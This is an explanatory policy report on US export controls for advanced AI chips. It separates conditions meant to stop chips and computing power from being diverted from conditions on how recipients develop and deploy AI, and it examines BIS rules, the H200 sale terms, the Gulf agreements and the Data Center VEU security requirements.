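# Conditions on AI chip exports: preventing diversion versus governing how recipients develop and deploy AI

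## What is the difference between guarding chips and regulating how they are used?

Advanced AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. A large model needs thousands of them working together in a data center, and only a handful of companies in a few countries can make them. A supplier state is one whose law controls the export of these chips or the equipment that makes them. It can refuse a sale or permit it, with or without conditions. The United States, the most important supplier state, has so far used its conditions mainly to keep chips, and the computing power they provide, away from China and other rivals.

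Some researchers would also use export controls to influence how countries regulate AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that only countries with internationally certified regulation of the most advanced AI should be able to import the best chips.

Guarding chips and regulating their use call for different terms of supply. A diversion-prevention condition is meant to stop diversion, in which exported chips, or the computing power they provide, pass to a person or country the supplier state has not approved. A ban on resale is the simplest example. A conduct condition sets rules for how the recipient itself develops, tests, secures or deploys AI. The recipient can be the state where the chips are located, the company that runs the data center (the operator), or the company that trains models on the chips (the developer), which may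 be the operator or one of its customers.

### Why suppliers have leverage

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, but it depends on other companies to make them. In the typical Nvidia supply chain described in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), TSMC of Taiwan may fabricate the processor, while SK hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the high-bandwidth memory. An advanced packaging process joins the two, and contract manufacturers assemble the finished system. TSMC needs lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company, to print the finest circuits. AI chips of all brands come almost entirely from a single company in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

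Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration in the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The most advanced lithography scores 10,000 because ASML has a monopoly on it. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, since TSMC holds about 90% of the market, and high-bandwidth memory scores 4,174. Cloud computing scores only 1,410 and the use of leading AI models about 1,150. A government that wants to attach conditions to AI will therefore have far fewer sellers to deal with in chip manufacturing than in AI models. Many steps of the AI chain also have fewer suppliers than nuclear technology does. Belfield counted one to three companies at each of these steps, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers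 for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control.

Chips are also easier to control because they are physical. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observed that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas large chip clusters are hard to hide, and chips can be withheld from buyers, counted and measured by their computing power.

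A supplier has leverage beyond a single sale because buyers return for more chips to avoid falling behind. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, an operator that held 1% of the total and then stopped buying would hold 0.3% after one year and about 0.09% after two. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the total slowed to that pace, the operator would still fall to 0.16% after two years. New designs also replace old ones quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell generation has largely replaced the H100 and H200 in its sales. Processor wafers, packaging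 and memory have all been in short supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, so a seller who turns one buyer away can probably find another.

This leverage has limits. No state owns the whole supply chain, and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that American chip designers depend on Asian factories, which depend in turn on foreign equipment. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that if the United States restricted its allies too, the Netherlands and Japan might refuse further curbs on chip-making equipment for China, or even lift existing ones. China also has leverage. Akimitsu puts its share of primary gallium, a metal that chips require, at about 99%, and China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. The concentration of supply may not last either.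 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites one assessment that places China generations behind in key equipment and another that finds its chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. The paper concludes that controls built on chip supply will work only for a limited time. Whatever the supplier's market share, a threat to withhold chips affects only future purchases, so a recipient that already has what it needs for one dangerous project has less to lose.

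### How an export control works

An export control forbids shipping certain goods abroad without a government license. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls on AI chips. BIS reviews each exporter's license application under a published policy of presumed approval, presumed denial, or case-by-case review.

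A condition is a term on which BIS grants a license or agrees to consider one. In January 2026, for instance, BIS stopped presuming denial for sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began reviewing them case by case if the applicant met certain conditions. These included a cap on volume and screening of customers who might use the chips remotely.

Chips remain subject to export controls after the original sale is approved. Sending them from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and handing them to someone else within the same country is an in-country transfer. Either can require a separate license.

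Whether a transaction needs a license depends partly on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important for AI chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. But a rule based only on destination would be easy to evade, since a Chinese company could put its data center in Malaysia. BIS therefore adds end-user rules, which depend on who will get the chips. In guidance of May 31, BIS (2026) restated the main one, which requires a license for chips meant for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule applies wherever the company operates, and *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* traces this worldwide scope to the controls of October 2023. End-use rules depend on what the chips will be used for, and a rule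 of November 2026 extends them to data centers that sell large amounts of computing power to companies covered by the end-user rule.

US law also applies to many chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a good made abroad with American technology can need a US license as if it had been made in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, confirms that the version for advanced chips covers destinations worldwide. BIS added more rules of this type in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*. Such rules let the US government set terms for a sale between a Taiwanese factory and a Gulf data center. The Carnegie Endowment's article called using the rule broadly against partners diplomatically and strategically risky.

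### Three tests

Both kinds of condition could appear in the same license, in similar legal language. Three questions tell them apart.

| Test | Diversion-prevention condition | Conduct condition |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the harm come from? | A third party that the supplier state has not approved | The recipient itself |
| What counts as a breach? | Chips or computing power reach that third party, or the recipient neglects a precaution against this | The recipient develops, tests, secures or deploys AI in a way the condition forbids, even if every chip is where it should be |
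| When does the duty end? | When no controlled chip remains to divert | When the recipient gives up the AI work or the models that the condition covers |

In two official US texts, the danger comes from someone other than an honest licensed buyer. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) justified the chip controls on the grounds that "foreign adversaries" want to use AI to strengthen their militaries. When BIS (2026) announced the November 2026 rule, it said the aim was to close a way around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

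Duties to guard chips and duties governing their use differ in how long they serve a purpose, though a supplier could write an expiry date into either. A ban on resale serves no purpose once the chips are scrap. A duty to test models is useful each time the developer trains a new one, and a duty to report accidents still matters after the chips are gone, since a finished model can run on other hardware for years.

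Suppose an operator in a country outside Group D:5 imports 20,000 chips under a US license. The license forbids resale and re-export, requires the operator to screen its customers, and bars it from serving companies headquartered in D:5 countries. The operator complies with every term. Inspectors find all 20,000 chips in their racks, and the customer list contains only approved names. The operator uses half the chips to train its own model, which can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. It never tests the model for that ability and sells it to its approved customers.

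The harm here comes from the company that the supplier state approved. No diversion has taken place, because no chip moved and no computing power went to an unapproved party. BIS might refuse the operator's next application, but it could not cite a broken promise, because the license contained none about how to build AI. Conversely, an operator could test every model carefully and report each accident within the hour, yet still be guilty of diversion because it secretly rented a thousand chips to a Chinese military laboratory.

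To reach the untested model, a supplier state would need conduct conditions. Five proposals recur:

- **Safety framework:** the developer publishes, and follows, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.
- **Evaluations:** the developer or an outside body tests a model for dangerous capabilities, usually before release.
- **Incident reports:** the developer or operator tells an authority about serious accidents, misuse or security breaches.
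- **Model-weight security:** whoever holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, protects them from theft.
- **Training-run notification:** the developer tells an authority that a training run above a set size is planned, under way or finished. Belfield describes 10^26 FLOP, or arithmetic operations, as the size that had become a standard trigger for extra scrutiny by 2024.

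Some conditions have features of both kinds. Model-weight security requirements protect against outside thieves, but they also dictate how a developer runs its own business. An end-use rule against weapons work restricts the recipient's own acts, but it only forbids a purpose and doesn't require the developer to be careful in other work. Reports on how customers use a data center can expose an unapproved customer or an undeclared training run, so the same records may help both to guard chips and to regulate their use. For such conditions, the tests show which parts guard chips and which parts regulate their use.

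### Three measures of comparison

Verifiability is how reliably an outsider can tell compliance from breach without taking the recipient's word for it. Controls on chips are relatively easy to verify because chips are physical objects. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats tracking new chips into known facilities as a separate problem from making sure that chips in those facilities are not used for anything forbidden. Even an inspector who watched every chip could learn that a large training run took place without learning what the finished model can do. Belfield notes that even developers often discover a model's abilities only after training or release.

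Intrusiveness is how much the outsider must see or control to reach that assurance. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that a chip is busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. Independent safety tests are much more intrusive because the testers need access to the model and perhaps to its weights. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial and strategic secrets and threats to personal privacy among the risks of governing AI through chips.

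Acceptability is whether a recipient state would agree to a condition and keep honoring it, given what it could buy elsewhere and what it regards as its own business. A state can reject a technically workable condition on legal, commercial or sovereignty grounds, which Koopmanschap and Barten expressly leave out of their analysis. It can also object solely to being ranked below other states. When the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers for chip access in January 2025, India and Israel complained that they were not in the top tier, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The three measures often conflict. For example, an inspector who may open every file can verify more, but a government is less likely to let that inspector in.

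## What do current export rules require to keep chips and computing power from rivals?

The main US controls date from October 7, 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chip-making items (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). BIS strengthened them in October 2023 to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the aim was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in AI Frontiers, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, 2026).

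The rules in force in December 2026 cover renting chips as well as shipping them. Most of their terms are meant to prevent diversion. Others are commercial and secure money, supply or investment for the United States. Very few affect how a recipient develops or deploys AI, and those do so indirectly.

### The license for remote computing

For years a Chinese company could rent computing power from chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS concluded in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside its export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

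BIS narrowed this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, before the public had a chance to comment. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. (Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where most people would write AI.)

The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the sender knows the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies covered by the existing end-user rule. That rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in a D:5 country or Macau. The license requirement also applies to indirect access, such as through a reseller. BIS reviews applications case by case.

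Access becomes significant above 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips involved. The strongest chips that BIS will consider licensing for China under its January 2026 terms have a TPP of just under 21,000, so about 570 of them would reach the threshold. An operator with 20,000 such chips would reach it by renting out less than 3% of its capacity.

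The threshold is also low compared with what the largest training runs need. For 16-bit arithmetic, 12,000,000 TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size often proposed as a trigger for extra scrutiny, would take more than four years of continuous computing. The license requirement therefore applies to many customers who could not train a leading model on the computing power they rent.

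An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work among linked data centers, because access to all of them counts toward the same total. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and it advises companies with several sites to check whether theirs might be combined. The rule also withdraws a common provision that can exempt foreign-made products from US control if they contain only a small share of American content, so a controlled American chip remains covered after someone builds it into a foreign server.

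A license may become necessary years after delivery. Suppose a data center in Europe imports chips to serve local banks and later rents most of them to a Chinese developer. The change of use counts as a transfer that needs a license, even though the chips have not moved or changed owners. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must obtain the license, even if they had no role in the original sale. The supplier state thus keeps legal authority over how the operator uses the chips throughout their working life. A conduct condition would require similar authority, since a developer may start a dangerous project long after the chips arrive.

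Data centers that provided this much computing power to such companies before the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they wish to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments of this kind as contestable.

Because the license requirement depends on what the sender knows, BIS also requires data centers, exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) lists checks from earlier BIS guidance, including whether the customer was in business before October 2022, which helps to expose shell companies, where its money comes from, and who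 ultimately owns it. Anyone who knows or has reason to know of a violation involving a chip must also avoid further transactions involving that chip. The customer checks all concern identity and finances, and none requires the operator to find out whether the customer tests its models.

The rule for renting is in one respect more lenient than the rule for buying. The January 2026 text keeps a presumption of denial when a Chinese company wants chips for its own data center outside China, but BIS now considers the license case by case if the company rents the same computing power from someone else.

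### Five more countries and an American exemption

The November rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the customer is. The stated reason is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

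Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) pointed out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its list. Singapore is a center of technology distribution, and Malaysia and Thailand have large electronics industries, but neither fact shows that a government tolerates smuggling. Without that evidence, a listed country cannot easily tell what it must change to get off the list.

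BIS also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The consequences it listed include import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. A recipient state therefore has reason to police diversion even if it has made no promises. BIS did not tie these consequences to how the state regulates its own AI developers.

Chips sent to a company that is headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter or other sender files certain reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without the license that a Malaysian competitor would need. BIS may trust American owners more because US authorities can reach them directly. The exemption gives American companies a commercial advantage, although the rule is meant to prevent diversion. They are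 still subject to the data-center license requirement, which applies worldwide and would cover an American operator in Malaysia that rents more than the threshold to Chinese companies.

Under the rule, chip factories and packaging companies must also presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-center chips, and BIS has given designers in some countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This is meant to stop a designer from getting through a foreign factory what it couldn't buy from Nvidia. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had never enforced.

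### The exemption for recommender systems

The data-center license does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to predict which products, posts or videos a person will choose. BIS says it exempted these systems because they "do not pose the same national security threat" as other advanced AI.

Without this exemption, an operator could work out its obligations from who owns each customer and how much computing power it sells them. To use the exemption, an operator also has to know what the customer is computing. That is harder to establish because a recommender can run on the same chips as a language model, and a large retailer or social media company may develop both.

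Suppose an operator rents 1,000 chips of 20,000 TPP each to a Chinese retailer, for a total of 20,000,000 TPP. The retailer uses 700 of them to recommend products and 300 to train a language model. If the recommender's share does not count toward the threshold, the remaining 6,000,000 TPP is well below it and the operator needs no license. But if the retailer moves 301 more chips to the language model, the language model's total rises to 12,020,000 TPP and the operator needs a license, even though the customer, the building and the monthly bill have not changed.

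The operator could rely on the retailer's written statement, which reveals little about the retailer's business but is only as reliable as the retailer. It could set aside separate machines for the recommender and forbid other work on them by contract, although someone would still have to check that the retailer complied. Records of how the chips communicate, or of which programs they run, might provide better evidence but expose business secrets. Inspecting the code and data would expose still more. BIS can choose how much proof to demand, but it needs some evidence about the workload to apply the exemption.

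People could also reasonably dispute where the boundary is drawn. BIS names "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of advanced AI, and a social media recommender selects the posts that millions of people see. A government that feared propaganda more than weapons research might restrict such a system.

Even so, the exemption doesn't turn the license into a conduct condition. The license is still meant to prevent harm from companies the United States has not approved, and an operator without D:5 or Macau customers never has to find out what its machines are computing. Nor does the operator have to find out what a finished model can do or whether its developer built it carefully. The exemption does weaken the argument that export controls cannot depend on the purpose of a computation, because this one already does. But a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities would require information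 that a record of a customer's category of work could not provide.

### Terms for selling H200s to China

The case-by-case review that BIS introduced on January 15, 2026, for sales to China and Macau covers chips below 21,000 TPP whose memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It applies only to exports from the United States. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists what the exporter must certify and document:

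| Term | Kind |
|---|---|
| Sales do not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from them | Commercial |
| Total computing power sold to China and Macau in a given product is at most 50% of that shipped to US customers | Commercial, and also meant to preserve the US lead |
| An independent US laboratory confirms the chips' specifications, by sampling if it wishes | Diversion |
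| The buyer screens its customers and physically secures the chips | Diversion |
| The exporter lists intended remote users with a location or headquarters in any of eight destinations, including China, Russia and Iran | Diversion |
| The chips do not serve military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons purposes | Diversion and conduct |
| Cloud providers and their customers do not pass on model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission | Diversion and conduct |

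The Trump administration announced the sales in December 2025 under an arrangement to pay 25% to the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). A tariff collected when the chips enter the country for laboratory testing helps carry out this arrangement. The testing therefore both guards against the export of more powerful chips than the license allows and brings the chips to a place where the government can tax them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave a commercial reason for the overall policy in the bureau's January 2026 announcement, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

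If BIS approves a Chinese internet company as a buyer, that company's own use of the chips no longer counts as diversion. The remaining danger is that computing power will pass from the company to the Chinese military or another prohibited user in China, where American officials have little freedom to inspect. Fudan University cites Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, who doubted that BIS could verify where the chips went and how buyers used them.

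The term on model weights goes further than the others. It applies when a Chinese buyer rents out the chips as a cloud provider, and it binds both the provider and its customers. On a literal reading, none of them could publish the weights of a model trained on those chips, because publication would give the weights to many undisclosed users. Several Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models. BIS is still concerned with third parties, as in any diversion-prevention condition. But a company could break this term without moving any chips, and the duty would outlast the chips. In both respects it resembles a conduct condition on how developers deploy AI, though it does not require them to test a model or make it safer.

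The 50% cap limits how much computing power China may buy, and the limit rises with American sales. According to AI Frontiers, it could allow as many as 2 million H200s, and Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than that by April 2026. The article estimated that the United States had between 9 and 12 times as much AI computing power as China, and argued that the cap was too generous to preserve that ratio. It proposed basing the limit on the ratio itself. Large deliveries were slow to follow the change in policy. In March 2026, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that national security requirements had held up shipments and might lead China to abandon the purchases.

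### Assurances from the Gulf

The United States used a different instrument for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which are partners rather than rivals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to two companies in those countries, according to Fudan University. Alper and Nellis reported that Saudi Arabia had to give host-government assurances, which are state-to-state promises that the chips will be used safely and securely. Such assurances make the host government answerable, in addition to the company bound by the license. If chips are diverted, the supplier state can raise the matter with a ministry that has police and customs officers.

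The UAE also accepted American security and compliance conditions, including the removal of equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The removal requirement is best understood as a precaution against diversion, since it keeps a Chinese supplier's hardware away from American chips. But it is more demanding than a ban on resale, because it limits what else a recipient may install in its own facilities.

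Both governments also agreed to commercial terms that committed them to invest in the United States. According to Fudan University, the UAE pledged about $1.4 trillion for American energy and AI projects over ten years. In March 2026, the Commerce Department said it was discussing how to formalize the approach it took in these agreements.

The terms described in these two accounts include no duty to test models, report accidents or give notice of large training runs. The Gulf agreements show that some governments will promise the United States more than careful record-keeping in return for chips. They are weaker evidence that a government would accept conditions on how it develops and deploys AI, because a promise to invest or to replace equipment leaves a state free to decide which AI it develops. The size of the investment pledge also suggests that these buyers had more to bargain with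 than most.

### The tiered draft of March 2026

In early March 2026 the administration was considering a worldwide licensing system in which the conditions would grow with the size of the installation. Alper and Nellis saw a draft with these terms:

| Size of installation | Reported terms | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | To avoid a license, the exporter monitors the chips and the recipient uses software that prevents it from linking them to others in a cluster | Diversion, with a limit on the recipient's own use |
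| Up to 100,000 chips | The recipient state gives assurances to the United States | Diversion |
| Up to 200,000 chips | US export control officials might also visit | Diversion |
| 200,000 chips or more | The recipient state invests in US AI data centers or gives security guarantees | Commercial or diversion |

Fudan University described the top tier differently, saying that a recipient would have to provide both the security assurances and the investment. Its analysts also expected applicants for medium-sized clusters to disclose their business model, their tenants and the architecture of their AI models. They inferred this from existing US practice, since the government never published the draft. Requiring applicants to disclose model architecture would have given US officials information about the design of the AI itself, well beyond customer lists.

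The anti-clustering software would have come closest to a condition on recipients' conduct. It would have kept a small buyer from combining its chips with others to train a larger model, even if all the chips belonged to approved owners. It might also have made small shipments less useful to smugglers trying to assemble a large cluster. But it would have limited only the amount of computing power, not how carefully a recipient used it.

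Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the draft could help the government prevent diversion. Khan also called its requirements "overly broad" because they applied globally, and saw a risk that officials would use them as leverage over allies. If the supplier state attaches investment demands to a security license, recipients have reason to doubt that the other terms are about security. A White House official disowned the draft in comments to Axios, and on March 13 the government's regulatory website listed it as withdrawn.

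The November rule is narrower and drops the investment demand. In five countries, it requires a license for all recipients except American-owned ones. Elsewhere, it applies its size threshold only to the computing power that companies from D:5 countries and Macau receive. Neither of these new requirements applies to a French company that builds a cluster of 200,000 chips for French customers.

### How much diversion takes place?

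The rules are detailed, but the evidence on the scale of smuggling and remote access is weak. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not say how much remote computing its November rule was meant to stop. AI Frontiers described estimates of the smuggling rate as uncertain.

Individual cases are limited evidence of how many chips are diverted. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, is under investigation over possible violations of chip export controls. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. The $12 billion is the reported value of all the deals, and the diverted share could be anywhere from none to a large part of it. Cases also include only diversion that someone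 has noticed, and a rise in their number may reflect better enforcement rather than more smuggling.

An analyst could instead estimate how much AI computing power China has, subtract what it made or imported legally, and treat the remainder as smuggled. Errors in any of those figures would make the result wrong. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips, while the research company SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Choosing one figure over the other would change the smuggling estimate by the computing power of about 600,000 Ascend chips, each of which is less powerful than an H200.

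Chinese models trained on American chips are not proof of diversion either. AI Frontiers considers it likely that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the controls tightened in 2023. Other developers may have rented chips abroad while BIS still treated remote access as outside its rules. License applications from existing data centers, due by February 17, 2027, should give BIS better figures on that rented computing power, at least from the operators that comply.

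## What did US data-center authorizations ask of operators abroad?

A license normally covers a particular sale, so BIS may have to examine the same foreign buyer many times. Under its Validated End User (VEU) program, BIS vets a buyer once, and exporters can then ship that buyer approved goods without a license for each shipment. The general version of the program, which dates from 2007, covers China and India, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024).

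On October 2, 2024, BIS added a data-center version of its Validated End-User program, called the Data Center VEU. It rewrote the terms in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Both sets of terms were mainly precautions against diversion. The 2025 terms also limited where companies could train the most advanced models and prohibited some human rights abuses, but neither set required anyone to test a model.

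### The 2024 application

An operator could seek the status for a data center in any country where advanced chips need a US license, except those in Group D:5. BIS tied each authorization to specific sites. An approved operator could move chips between its own authorized sites in the same country, but not to another company there, and it needed separate permission to send them abroad. BIS expected about ten applications.

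The applicant had to give BIS:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law or exceptional circumstances prevented this
- an account of any dealings with organizations on US sanctions and export-control lists
- its physical and network security arrangements, including the network's design and service providers
- its personnel rules, including which employees could enter the data center or log in to its systems
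- a plan for identifying, investigating and reporting incidents
- a supply-chain plan to keep out prohibited technology and vendors
- a "technology control plan" describing how much computing power each end use required
- its procedures and staff training for complying with export controls.

The technology control plan gave BIS a baseline for later comparison. BIS treated everything in an application as a continuing statement of fact and required prompt notice of any material change. Suppose an operator said it needed 15,000 chips to answer users' queries and 5,000 to train models, and later reversed the proportions. That could well count as a material change, in which case the operator would have to tell BIS about the large increase in training, even though the rule set no threshold for training runs and did not require operators to announce each one.

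A committee with members from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State was to decide on each application. It would consider the operator's compliance record, its relationships with American and foreign companies, its plans for future technology, the host country's export controls, and whether officials should visit before approval. If the committee approved the application, BIS would send a letter listing the permitted goods and the conditions. An operator that was refused could still apply for ordinary licenses.

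### Conditions, reports and visits

BIS gave five examples of conditions that the letter might contain. The operator might have to:

- meet physical and network security requirements
- deny access to people working for entities or countries of concern
- deny access to anyone working for a party on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign organizations
- admit US officials for inspections
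- keep the computing power it provided to entities or countries of concern below set thresholds.

BIS first adopted a general limit on rented computing power in November 2026, but two years earlier it was already prepared to impose one on approved operators as a condition of their status. A supplier state could use the same method to require safety tests, even if its general regulations did not cover them. It would have to justify the tests on national security or foreign policy grounds, because BIS said it would tailor conditions to those risks.

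Approved operators also had to report to BIS every six months. Each report would include, as appropriate, the operator's inventory of chips, when they arrived and who received them, how the operator was using its computing power, and a list of customers with a description of each one's use. The report for January through June was due on July 15. If a developer began a training run on January 2 and finished in March, BIS might first read about it more than six months after it began. The report could reveal a pattern of use, but it would come too late for anyone to examine a model before release.

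Inspections could in principle reveal more. The program requires written consent to periodic on-site reviews, according to BIS's *Validated End User Program FAQs*. In the 2024 rule, BIS explained that these reviews of data centers were meant to guard against "misuse and diversion" of computing resources. Misuse must therefore mean something other than diversion, but section 748.15 of the regulations, which sets out the program, does not define it.

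Under the rule, inspectors were to check only whether the operator was meeting the conditions of its authorization. They could object if it used its chips for weapons work, which the program prohibited, but they could object to an untested model only if the letter contained a condition about testing. None of BIS's five examples did.

### Universal and national status

The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended the license requirement for advanced chips to every country and limited how much computing power could be installed in many of them. It also placed controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) presented the changes as a way to spread AI while keeping it from people who might use it for weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance. Most duties were to begin on May 15, 2025.

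The rule divided the Data Center VEU into two versions. Universal status let companies headquartered in a top tier of trusted countries, which included the United States, operate data centers in many countries under one authorization. National status covered a company's data centers in a particular country and was open, with some limits, to companies from anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries.

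The country limits gave operators a reason to apply for authorization, because an approved operator would not have to compete with other buyers in its country for a share of the chips. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips sold under an ordinary license would count against the host country's allocation. Sales to companies with national or universal status would not, and a company with national status would receive its own allocation.

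BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which contains its guidelines for approved data centers, limited where companies with universal status could place their AI computing power. A company could place at most 25% of its total in countries outside the top tier and at most 7% in any one of them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. An American company with a million identical chips could therefore install up to 250,000 outside the top tier but no more than 70,000 in any one country there, so it would need at least four host countries to use its full allowance.

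The owner of the chips had to apply for either status. BIS recognized that other companies might own the building, guard it or use the computing power, and it could require written assurances from them. A developer that only rented chips would not normally apply, so to impose safety duties on that developer, BIS would have had to seek a separate assurance or make the operator write the duties into its rental contract.

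### Promises from the host government

Under the 2024 program, the review committee would consider whether the host country had given the United States assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. The operator could not supply these itself, so its national government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments. BIS described this step in the rule's explanatory preamble. The list of review factors in section 748.15 mentions only the host country's export controls and its support for international export-control agreements.

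The 2025 terms gave the government's promise a clearer legal effect. Under paragraph 12 of Supplement No. 10, an operator based outside the top tier could receive national status only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke national status for companies in that country and stop companies with universal status from operating there. Even an operator that had followed every rule could lose its status because of a dispute between governments. This risk also gave every approved operator in the country a reason to want its government to keep the promise.

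Some risks can be managed only with a promise from the operator's government. Paragraph 14 required operators to have procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, but a private company cannot stop its own government from taking them. The government can promise not to take them, and it can promise to admit foreign inspectors.

A host government's assurance could also include conditions on how recipients develop and deploy AI. For example, a state could promise to require its developers to test their models and to enforce that requirement under its own law. BIS did not specify any such promise in the 2024 rule or in Supplement No. 10. "Safe" use could be read to include careful development, but it could equally mean that nobody steals or resells the chips.

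### The security requirements

The guidelines in Supplement No. 10 have 19 paragraphs. BIS gave operators until January 15, 2026, a year after publication, to comply with three of them.

Paragraph 14 covered buildings, networks and data. An operator had to meet security controls consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's most demanding standard for commercial cloud services, and have an accredited outside assessor attest to this every year. The areas holding the main servers could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time. It also needed ways to detect tampering with hardware and software.

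Paragraph 15, on the security of AI systems, required operators to follow National Security Agency guidance and keep logs of use, including the use of fine-tuning tools, which adapt an existing model with further training. Operators that held the weights of the most advanced closed models had to store them on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a connection's limit would still allow someone to extract the weights within six months, the connection had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. A one-terabyte model could be extracted in that time at about 63 kilobytes per second.

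Paragraph 18 required a background check for anyone who could enter the data center unescorted. The operator had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country or Macau, and do additional vetting of former employees of companies based there. It also had to run a program to detect insider threats.

Operators got no extra year to meet the other security duties. These included checks on foreign ownership, secure shipping with reports of theft within 30 days, and verifiable disposal of old chips. Operators also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment made by companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Some duties also applied to an operator's parent companies and subsidiaries. A foreign company had to follow the US rules on outbound investment as if it were American, which would have affected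 its business well beyond the data center.

### Limits on training and use

Paragraph 7 of Supplement No. 10 came closest to regulating AI development. An approved company needed BIS's permission to train one of the most advanced closed models outside the top-tier countries, or to rent out computing power for such training to a company headquartered outside them. It did not need permission to rent out chips for running finished models, or to fine-tune an advanced model using no more than 25% of the computing used in the original training.

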